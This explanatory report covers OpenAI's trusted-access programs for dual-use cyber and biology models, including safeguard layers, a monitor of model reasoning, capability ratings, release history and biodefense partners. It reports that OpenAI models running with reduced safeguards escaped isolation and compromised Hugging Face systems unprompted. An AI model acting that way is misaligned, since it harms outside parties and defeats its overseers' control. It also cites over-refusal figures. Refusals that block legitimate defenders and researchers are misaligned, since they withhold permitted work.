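# Rosalind Biodefense and Trusted Access for Cyber: how OpenAI releases dual-use models to vetted defenders

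## Why the same request can protect or harm, and how OpenAI rates the risk

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, offers some of its AI models' cybersecurity and biology abilities only to users it has approved. It calls this trusted access, and during 2026 it released a series of sensitive capabilities this way. These abilities are dual-use, meaning people can use them to protect or to harm, and a request for help often reads the same in both cases.

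OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner does not want. A developer who sends this request probably means to fix the flaws or report them privately to whoever maintains the program. But the word "my" doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user. An intruder who has copied somebody else's code can type the same sentence, and a correct answer would list the same flaws.

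Or suppose a biologist asks how changing one amino acid, a building block of proteins, alters what a protein does. Drug researchers ask this all the time. OpenAI tests its models on a version of the question, using laboratory measurements of 411 such changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a general-purpose model OpenAI released that September, explains why. Predicting the effects of changes to SHP2 is not a threat in itself, but a model that does it well might also help somebody design the features that make a pathogen dangerous.

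The two requests are ambiguous in different ways. In the cyber case, the missing fact is whether the person asking has permission to test that code, which someone could in principle check. No comparable permission applies to a question about a protein. The risk there depends on which organism the person will work on next and what they will do in a laboratory, perhaps months later. So judging a biology request depends more on who is asking and which institution backs them.

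The danger usually comes from a series of requests rather than a single one. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries more about persistent attempts than about a single bad answer. In cybersecurity, it assesses whole operations, because a user can spread an attack over several sessions or accounts so that each step is permissible on its own.

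### What stands between a request and an answer

OpenAI layers its safeguards so that a user who gets past one meets another. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline a request or give a safe partial answer. This suits clear cases, such as a request to steal passwords. Dual-use requests are harder because honest and dishonest users can ask for the same thing, so when OpenAI makes refusals stricter, the model also refuses some honest users. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 97.8% of harmless requests without needless refusal, down from 98.9%.

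Classifiers come next. These are separate automatic checks that OpenAI runs alongside the model, and they work in stages:

- On higher-risk uses, one kind watches the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has confirmed or dismissed the alarm.
- On all conversations, a fast classifier asks only whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity of a sensitive sort.
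- Anything it flags goes to a slower model, which OpenAI has trained to sort answers into a list of threats and to block the high-risk ones.

OpenAI uses these safeguards to block requests that the model alone would not refuse. For ordinary users, they prevent the model from helping with tasks such as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or searching for vulnerabilities at scale. But vaccine laboratories also troubleshoot respiratory virus experiments, and a classifier that sorts requests by content can't distinguish theirs from a harmful request with the same content.

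OpenAI also uses automated systems and, in some cases, human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse across an account's activity. With Astra, it added a monitor that inspects the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and that can pause the task. OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

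When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may also monitor it more closely, switch it to stricter refusals, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban it. One warning sign is repeated attempts at exploit chaining, which means linking several flaws into one working attack. Professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, also do this as part of their job. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field and gives this as a reason for expanding its trusted access programs.

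An outside test gives some idea of the safeguards' combined effect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that a safeguarded configuration of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused by SecureBio's criteria, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most people would accept that trade-off for a weapons-related subject, but it disproportionately affects biologists.

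### High and Critical

OpenAI decides how strong these safeguards must be using its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an updated version of a policy it first published in December 2023. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds for each field, High and Critical. OpenAI summarizes the difference in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*: a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes.

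| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | The model removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. It automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. | With tools but no human help, the model builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems. Or, from a broad goal alone, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets. |
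| **Biology and chemistry** | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards making a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Or, once connected to laboratory equipment, it carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. |
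| **What OpenAI must do** | Secure the model against theft and other attacks, and have strong safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. | Have sufficient safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. |

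A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

Neither rating bars a release. OpenAI can release a High model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board, which oversees these decisions through a committee, can reverse them. To show that its safeguards against malicious users suffice, OpenAI can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous capability, that monitors would catch them in time, or that the people who have access will not misuse it. Trusted access relies on the third argument. Because that argument depends on who the users are, the supporting evidence consists of identity checks, established customer relationships, and a gradual widening of the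 user group while OpenAI watches for abuse.

The ratings combine test scores with judgement. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI assumes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory knowledge, so it tests troubleshooting. Astra scored 56% on 322 virology questions, where 31% is roughly the 80th percentile for human experts. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tests design. Astra scored 0.40 on the SHP2 task, where 1 is perfect prediction and the provisional bar is 0.60. OpenAI admits that this bar was hard to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four current Critical tests in biology, and OpenAI rated it High.

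OpenAI rated the same model Critical in cybersecurity, choosing the more cautious reading of mixed evidence. Company experts gave Astra a goal and a browser's source code, but no further ideas. It produced a working attack in 29 hours and took another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had defences the test build lacked. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also saw Astra exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but recorded no success against fully hardened targets.

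The requirements for the Critical level are less clear in practice than the table suggests. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI gave examples of adequate safeguards only for High, and wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It had not yet done so when Astra came under suspicion in August 2026, but it promised an update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, the company introduced stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

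*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, rightly objected that the safeguard sections generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra only partly supports that conclusion. The prospect of a Critical rating delayed parts of the model's development and release by weeks, a significant setback for a company in a race. But although OpenAI commits to setting an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, the framework doesn't include those numbers, so outsiders have little to judge the final decision against.

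Under these definitions, the feared user in biology is a novice at the High level, and a check on credentials and institutions will turn most novices away. The same check is much less effective at the Critical level, where the feared user may be an expert who has credentials.

### Three ways to release a dual-use capability

OpenAI can release such a capability to everyone behind safeguards, give it to approved users, or keep it inside the company.

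General release reaches people who would never apply for special access, such as the volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software. But OpenAI must then set the model's refusals for the worst user it can plausibly expect. One of its tests asks for proof-of-concept exploits, small attacks that show that a flaw is real and help defenders decide what to fix first. Without special approval, Astra completes 2.4% of those tasks. A model this restricted is of little use to attackers or to a security team that needs to know which of two hundred reported flaws is urgent.

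Keeping the capability in-house means no outsider can use it, including defenders. OpenAI argues against doing this for long because others will not wait. When it launched its cyber program, it predicted that many providers would soon offer capable models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. By October 2026, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was describing a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use the new tools before attackers widely have them. The argument is convenient for a company that sells access, but it is hard to dismiss because OpenAI's restraint does not bind anyone else. It supports getting tools to defenders, but provides little support for giving them to everyone.

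A model can also do damage while it is still in internal use. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards broke out of the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Events like this are a reason to have safeguards during development.

Release to approved users is a middle option. OpenAI relaxes the restrictions for people it has checked and keeps them for everyone else. Many defenders avoid the friction, but the outcome depends on the checking. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope among the risks that remain with approved users. A legitimate researcher who fails the check, or never hears of the program, still faces the same restrictions as before.

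OpenAI mixes these options within a single launch. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra would go first to a limited set of approved organisations and within days to paying customers, while its strongest cyber capabilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Trusted access can therefore mean access to a model that others cannot use, or fewer restrictions on a model that everyone uses.

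OpenAI runs such programs in both fields. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 and was renamed Daybreak Access that August, gives vetted security workers fewer refusals from general-purpose models and, in some cases, access to specialised cyber models. GPT-Rosalind is a series of specialised models for life-sciences research, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. Rosalind Biodefense, announced on 29 May 2026, is an access program, not a separate model. Through it, OpenAI sponsors the use of GPT-Rosalind by developers who build defences against biological threats, and helps them launch their tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity as one of the first participants. The company builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can catch dangerous ones. In the same announcement,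 OpenAI widened access to GPT-Rosalind for selected US government and allied partners, through a separate application.

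## How vetted access became a repeated release method, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI first tried this kind of release in biology, months before it did so in cybersecurity. On 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level. It did not want to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Ordinary users would therefore get cautious answers on dual-use topics such as virology and genetic engineering. These would be general enough to help an expert think, but would omit the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

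Scientists who work on viruses need that detail too, and OpenAI planned an exception for them. It was drawing up rules to "grant vetted-institutions access to maximally helpful models", so that they could develop diagnostic tests, countermeasures and new testing methods. But in a footnote to the same post, OpenAI promised that the safeguards on a High model would "bar users from gaining expert capabilities". The two statements are consistent only if the vetted institutions already have the expertise, so that the model saves them time without giving them a dangerous new ability. OpenAI's later biology programs depend on the same assumption.

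Within weeks, in July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. ChatGPT agent carries out tasks in a web browser and other software for a user. The exception for institutions probably dates from the same summer. OpenAI's help page for it, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives no launch date, but it refers to a "recent post on biosafety work" and to the safety report for ChatGPT agent.

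Only "select institutions" that already had a service agreement with OpenAI could join, and they had to ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI considered each institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and planned use of the models. Admitted institutions got more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI still blocked answers connected with weapons or other acute risks, applied its usual policies and watched for abuse. It called the approach conservative and conceded that its standard safeguards could "create high friction for some researchers".

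The 2026 programs kept most of these terms. In 2025, however, biologists outside large institutions still had no way to get access, and nobody yet had a specialised model, only the existing models with looser limits.

### From biology to cybersecurity

OpenAI extended the idea to cybersecurity after its models' scores jumped on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The company reported these scores on 10 December in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), and said it would now plan as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity capability. It promised a trusted access program with several tiers, but said it was still deciding which capabilities to offer everyone. It also warned against relying on vetted access alone.

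From February 2026 the releases came in quick succession:

- 5 February: OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its stated reason was that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also slowed down good-faith work.
- 14 April: In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was opening the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less than GPT-5.4 and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI said it was preparing for more capable models due over the next few months, but its rival Anthropic had also released a restricted model, Claude Mythos, a week earlier.
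- 16 April: OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind to selected business customers, with the aim of speeding up drug discovery and other research. As Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted, more than 100 scientists had recently called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI.
- 7 May: OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, because some approved users, such as penetration testers, were still running into refusals. It explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) that this first version was mainly more permissive, not more capable. A more capable version followed in June.
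- 29 May: OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense. It argued that biological AI was spreading, and that developers of defences should have strong tools before less responsible people did.
- 10 August: OpenAI divided its cyber program into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it cited the spread of AI-driven attacks and complaints from researchers about GPT-5.5-Cyber's refusals.
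- 11 September: OpenAI moved GPT-Rosalind from preview to general availability. In the software trade this means that a product has left its trial phase. Customers still need approval.
- 5 November: OpenAI released *GPT-6 Cyber*, a security version of Astra. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow.

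OpenAI opened a broad cybersecurity program early and then added narrower tiers, whereas in biology it started with a few institutions and gradually let in more.

### OpenAI's principles and its two policy papers

OpenAI set out three principles for its cyber work in the April announcement. "Democratized access" means making the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. To avoid choosing users arbitrarily, OpenAI wanted to use clear criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate over time. "Iterative deployment" means releasing a system carefully, watching what happens and adjusting it. "Ecosystem resilience" means helping defenders generally, for example with grants, contributions to open-source security projects and tools that find and fix flaws.

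The first principle has been the hardest to keep. An automatic check can verify applicants' identities, but it is much worse at establishing whether they need a model that writes attacks. For GPT-5.4-Cyber, existing members could only "express interest", and OpenAI started with a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. In the same post, the company said it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it has done so with its most permissive models, at least for the first weeks or months. OpenAI justifies starting small by citing its second principle, iterative deployment, which it has put ahead of the first whenever a model was new and powerful.

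OpenAI developed its reasoning in two policy papers, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026) and *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (4 June 2026). Each is a five-part plan with trusted access in the first part. In both, OpenAI predicts that capable AI will spread regardless of what the company does, and concludes that defenders need a head start.

The papers differ most over who should get that head start. In the cyber paper, OpenAI describes levels of access ranging from people who want to secure their own code to organisations that protect millions of others. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such models themselves, so OpenAI proposes reaching them through security companies and other intermediaries. The biodefense paper has no level for individuals. OpenAI reserves access for institutions with suitable expertise, governance and safeguards,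 including government laboratories, academic groups, companies and nonprofits.

This is partly because the risks differ, since checking institutions is the main barrier against novices in biology. The defences also work differently. Once a programmer has fixed a software flaw, users can often install the fix within days. OpenAI notes that "Biology is physical", so a promising vaccine design still needs laboratories, trials and factories. Much of the biodefense paper therefore consists of requests to governments, for instance to pay for testing facilities and manufacturing. A head start of a few months helps less when the defence takes years to build. However, better vaccines and outbreak detection also help against natural diseases, so they are useful even if no one ever attacks.

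OpenAI also defines the limits of the two programs differently. The biodefense paper excludes from approved uses dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, and takes its definition from a US executive order. The cyber paper rules out "destructive, disruptive, or malicious cyber activity" without a comparable outside definition, so OpenAI decides in each case what counts.

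The biodefense paper is also more careful about evidence. Its fifth part is a plan to measure both the misuse risk and the benefit, and to separate "promising demonstrations from validated progress". The cyber paper has no such plan. Its fifth part is about ordinary users, who already send ChatGPT over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam, and the paper ends by saying OpenAI is confident that AI can shift the balance towards defence. The lack of a measurement plan is odd, because the benefits should be easier to measure in cybersecurity, where one can count the flaws that defenders have fixed and record how long the fixes took.

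### Why OpenAI kept using the method

The programs' launch dates fit the capability ratings well. The biology program appeared at about the time of the first High rating in biology, and the cyber program appeared on the day OpenAI released its first model rated High in cyber. Astra's Critical rating then came with a narrower release of its cyber capabilities. But a rating only requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, not to vet customers. In the safety report for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a later model in the Rosalind series, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, "as we did for GPT-5.5". Yet GPT-5.5 was available to ordinary users and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was not, so the rating alone cannot explain the restriction.

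Complaints about refusals account for more of OpenAI's repeated use of vetted access. The company has acknowledged the problem since the 2025 life-science program, and each new cyber model has been partly an attempt to fix it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built to refuse less, still failed to complete more than two in five requests on the company's own advanced test. Other developers had the same problem. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

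When Hugging Face staff were investigating the July break-in by OpenAI's models, AI providers' guardrails could not distinguish the staff from attackers, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, to reconstruct some 17,600 logged events. Because they ran the model on their own machines, the stolen passwords in the logs never left the company. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access program.

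The High rating made it hard for OpenAI to justify answering the complaints by relaxing refusals for everybody. Keeping refusals strict for everybody would have satisfied the rating, but defenders would have gone elsewhere, as Hugging Face did. Approving some users is the obvious way to resolve this conflict, and OpenAI has probably repeated the method mainly because the conflict returns with each stronger model.

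Several commentators explained the April releases more simply, as a response to Anthropic. The week before, Anthropic had unveiled Mythos and restricted access to it through a program called Project Glasswing. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's answer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) did the same in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a blog entry with the same title as OpenAI's announcement. He found the announcement "difficult to follow". Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) mentioned "Anthropic envy" as a possible reading, but described a safer pattern of releases emerging.

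OpenAI had promised its cyber program in December 2025 and launched it in February, so Mythos cannot have inspired the method. Mythos may well have affected the timing and scale of the April expansion, because a week is enough time to bring forward an announcement, though probably not enough to train and test a new model.

That spring, Anthropic held back a whole frontier model, while OpenAI released GPT-5.4 generally and gave approved users a version with fewer restrictions and some extra abilities, so people without approval missed less. In its cyber paper three weeks after Mythos, OpenAI criticised the idea of limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners". It named no company, but the description fits Glasswing.

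By November this difference had narrowed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). OpenAI intends to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers. Still, its criticism of limiting access to very small groups was easier to make in April, when its specialised model was a variant of GPT-5.4. It had rated GPT-5.4 High, but it rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical.

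There is less evidence for government pressure. OpenAI says that conversations with federal and state governments shaped both the cyber paper and the May release, and in 2025 it was already working with US and British government institutes on biological risk. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) observed that policymakers were paying closer attention to how companies test and release AI. But none of this shows that the government forced OpenAI to act. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that expects regulation has good reason to show restraint without an order, and the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI acted for that reason or out of ordinary caution.

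OpenAI was also trying to influence the government. The day before OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) described a new report from the company as a "policy pitch". OpenAI used the report to ask for greater access to medical and scientific data, and for investment in computing, laboratories and energy, all of which would benefit a model for drug companies.

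The commercial motive is fairly clear from the terms. In 2025 an institution needed a service agreement before it could apply. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna among the model's early users. In cybersecurity, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how security companies would build OpenAI's models into the products they sell. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, which is probably both public-spirited and a way to win customers who will pay later.

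Profit explains why OpenAI would rather release these capabilities than keep them in-house, but it does not explain the restrictions very well, since turning applicants away loses sales. OpenAI also tightened the rules with Astra, whereas a company motivated only by profit would be expected to loosen them as its models became more valuable.

### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its main account of the break-in, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It describes measures for the company's own research: stronger isolation for test systems, closer monitoring and more training against cheating. Neither this account nor the update on the pace of development that OpenAI had issued a week earlier changed which customers could use which models. Leaving access unchanged was reasonable, since the models had escaped from an internal test and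 no customer was involved.

But the incident exposed a gap in the reasoning behind trusted access. The models had been running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI also removes some safeguards for approved cyber users. In the August Daybreak announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that such use carries risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model may do something its user never intended. Checking a customer's identity helps only with misuse, because an honest penetration tester could still start a model that attacks the wrong company.

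In that announcement, OpenAI tightened the conditions for customers in two ways that did not change who could qualify. From 1 September it required individual Daybreak members to log in with hardware security keys, physical devices that prevent anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. It also urged customers of Codex, its coding tool, to switch on an automatic review of risky actions.

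The September post on Astra changed who got access first. In the spring, approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals within two weeks of its release. With Astra, OpenAI opened advanced cyber work first to a small group of alpha testers and promised Daybreak Blue members access afterwards, so approval under the existing program was not enough for a time. OpenAI expected this to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run.

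Astra also refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A good record or verified job can now unlock more help, while suspicious activity can take away help that an ordinary user would get. This makes errors more harmful to honest users, because a security researcher whose work resembles an attack may end up with less access than someone who has never applied.

### What even approved users do not get

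OpenAI withholds some capabilities even from its approved customers. For example, it said it had never intended to release the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It said that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it.

In May and June, OpenAI had begun training several such research models, which it did not intend to release. It also delayed work on models it planned to sell, holding back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

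Nobody had told the prototype behind the break-in to attack Hugging Face, so vetting customers would not have made it safe to release. Keeping such a model in-house protects customers, but not necessarily others.

Trusted access would be poorly suited to some discoveries even if the model behaved perfectly. For example, a model might find a mathematical weakness in one of the cryptographic algorithms that keep online payments and messages secret, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether to share the method with its approved defenders.

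The usual argument for giving defenders a tool early is that they can find and fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Here, thousands of organisations might have to replace the algorithm in their own systems, which could take years. Anyone who learned the method in the meantime could use it against those that had not finished, so even a small leak from a group of approved users would be serious. Most defenders would not need the method, because they could move to another algorithm without knowing exactly what was wrong with the old one.

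## What Rosalind Biodefense offers, to whom, and who pays

OpenAI made two offers in its announcement of 29 May 2026. Rosalind Biodefense was for developers, the only group OpenAI promised to sponsor. OpenAI also offered selected government and allied teams access through a separate route, but didn't say whether they would have to pay. The Decoder conflated the two offers in the headline of *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, reporting that OpenAI was giving the model away to help governments.

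### What each offer covers

Qualified developers anywhere in the world can apply to Rosalind Biodefense. On its application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI invites academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and small to mid-sized companies. Accepted applicants can use GPT-Rosalind for free through OpenAI's API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. OpenAI also promises "launch support" but doesn't explain what this includes.

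The program covers a wide range of work:

- epidemiological modelling, which means predicting how a disease will spread
- biosurveillance and early detection of outbreaks
- screening, for example of orders for synthetic DNA
- non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air
- medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests
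- general preparedness, such as planning a response before an outbreak starts

OpenAI expects the model to do fairly ordinary jobs in these projects, such as summarising research, combining data that different institutions recorded in different ways, running simulations and helping to write laboratory protocols. Much of this isn't very sensitive. A team forecasting hospital admissions could probably use a mainline model with few refusals, so the program's main benefit to them is that it's free. Approval matters more to people who design countermeasures or study dangerous sequences.

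Applicants must explain how they will work safely and share their results. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for distributing the results as widely as possible. It also asks for a budget and what the team could do "with different levels of funding". OpenAI describes only free use of its model and unspecified launch support, although the funding questions resemble those for a cash grant.

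Through the government offer, teams with an approved public-health or biodefense mission can use GPT-Rosalind for early-warning systems, outbreak planning, diagnostics and countermeasures. In its June biodefense paper, OpenAI called this route Government Trusted Access and said that the work must have clear limits, only authorised people may use the model, and experts must review its scientific output.

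### The first partners and their plans

Fourth Eon Biosecurity was the clearest example of a sponsored developer. Companies that make DNA to order usually compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. Somebody could evade this check by ordering an unfamiliar sequence that has the same harmful effect. Fourth Eon instead tries to predict what a sequence would do, an approach called function-based screening. Gary Abel, the company's co-founder, said it would test GPT-Rosalind in systems that analyse sequences and write detailed threat assessments.

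There is good evidence that the older kind of screening has gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) recounted how Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing systems failed to catch, and then patched the systems. But better screening only helps if DNA suppliers use it. President Trump told officials to produce a revised US screening policy by August 2025, and a year after that deadline they still hadn't. The Decoder also named SecureDNA as a user of GPT-Rosalind for DNA screening.

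The announcement lists the other three partners in its section on governments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is a US government laboratory in California, uses AI, supercomputers, simulation and laboratory tests together to design and evaluate possible countermeasures. Shankar Sundaram, who directs its Bioresilience Incubator, said the laboratory was examining how AI tools could help scientists identify stronger candidates and connect their designs with simulations and experiments.

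The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research centre that works mainly for the US government, intended to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform. It wanted to use the platform to screen mutant enzymes faster. These are altered versions of the proteins that drive chemical reactions in living things, and some might become treatments. The laboratory also wanted to characterise emerging biological threats, which is probably the most sensitive use that any of the first partners described, because finding out what makes a threat dangerous can also help somebody make one.

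The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine development. Its 100 Days Mission aims to make it possible to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. OpenAI gave CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind for this work, including work on the Ebola outbreak then under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The World Health Organization had declared that outbreak an emergency on 17 May, and no licensed vaccine existed for the strain (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). CEPI is an international coalition, not an arm of any government, so OpenAI evidently uses "allied partners" loosely.

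Nobody reported a result in May, which is fair enough for a launch.

### Results and agreements since May

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from any of these partners since then, or to have named new ones. In November, its *Rosalind* product page still described the program in a short paragraph that mentioned no outcomes. Some partners may have results they can't share. In June, OpenAI promised to publish high-level findings only where doing so would not spread dangerous information.

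Six months is too short to expect a vaccine or drug from Livermore or CEPI. The easiest early test of whether the program is useful would be in DNA screening, which is mostly software. Fourth Eon could compare how many disguised designs its system catches with and without GPT-Rosalind, and publish the two rates without the designs.

The published work with GPT-Rosalind comes from general research instead. In October nearly 2,000 copies of the model, working as agents, took 32 minutes to analyse the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes in mouse brains, using data from about 7.7 million cells. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) noted that scientists still have to test the proposed explanations in a laboratory. Analysing large biological data sets this quickly could be valuable in an outbreak, though this research was not a response to one.

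Since May, OpenAI has also made a large agreement with the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, but the agreement is not about GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published on 10 September, describes the agreement. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no licence fee for ChatGPT and half the usual price for usage. OpenAI also approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue.

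In one example from the announcement, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public-health agency, used OpenAI's tools to produce most of its initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes, down from days or months. But OpenAI doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind anywhere in the announcement, so it's unclear whether an agency that wanted the model would get the discount.

### Which agencies OpenAI briefed

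OpenAI told Buntz in May that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its biology plans, and that it was working to bring in agencies concerned with public health. In August a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer cited an anonymous source who described a recent series of briefings on biological risks for the White House and half a dozen agencies. OpenAI has not publicly named the agencies it briefed, and the article does not identify them either. According to the article, OpenAI was still aiming to give officials access to GPT-Rosalind, nearly three months after announcing the offer.

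OpenAI was more open about its cyber briefings, though the individual agencies are again not named. In April it showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders at an event in Washington. It was also briefing state governments and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

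Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had fewer officials to talk to about biology. The White House biosecurity team had grown to as many as 30 people by the end of the Biden administration. Former officials told the Post that the team then shrank rapidly and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. A White House official called the administration's commitment "clear and ongoing" but did not address the staffing.

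OpenAI also had no government process to follow. About a week before the May announcement, Trump postponed an executive order that would have set up a federal review of the most powerful AI models before their release. Buntz concluded from this that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access in biology. This seems right, although the order was about reviewing new models and might not have settled which agencies could use an existing one.

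### A billion dollars for cyber defenders

When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it committed $10 million in API credits for cyber defenders to use its models. CodePipelines' *OpenAI Expands Cyber Defense Grants* (2026) mentioned the same sum in April, along with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for the first partners. Later, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help.

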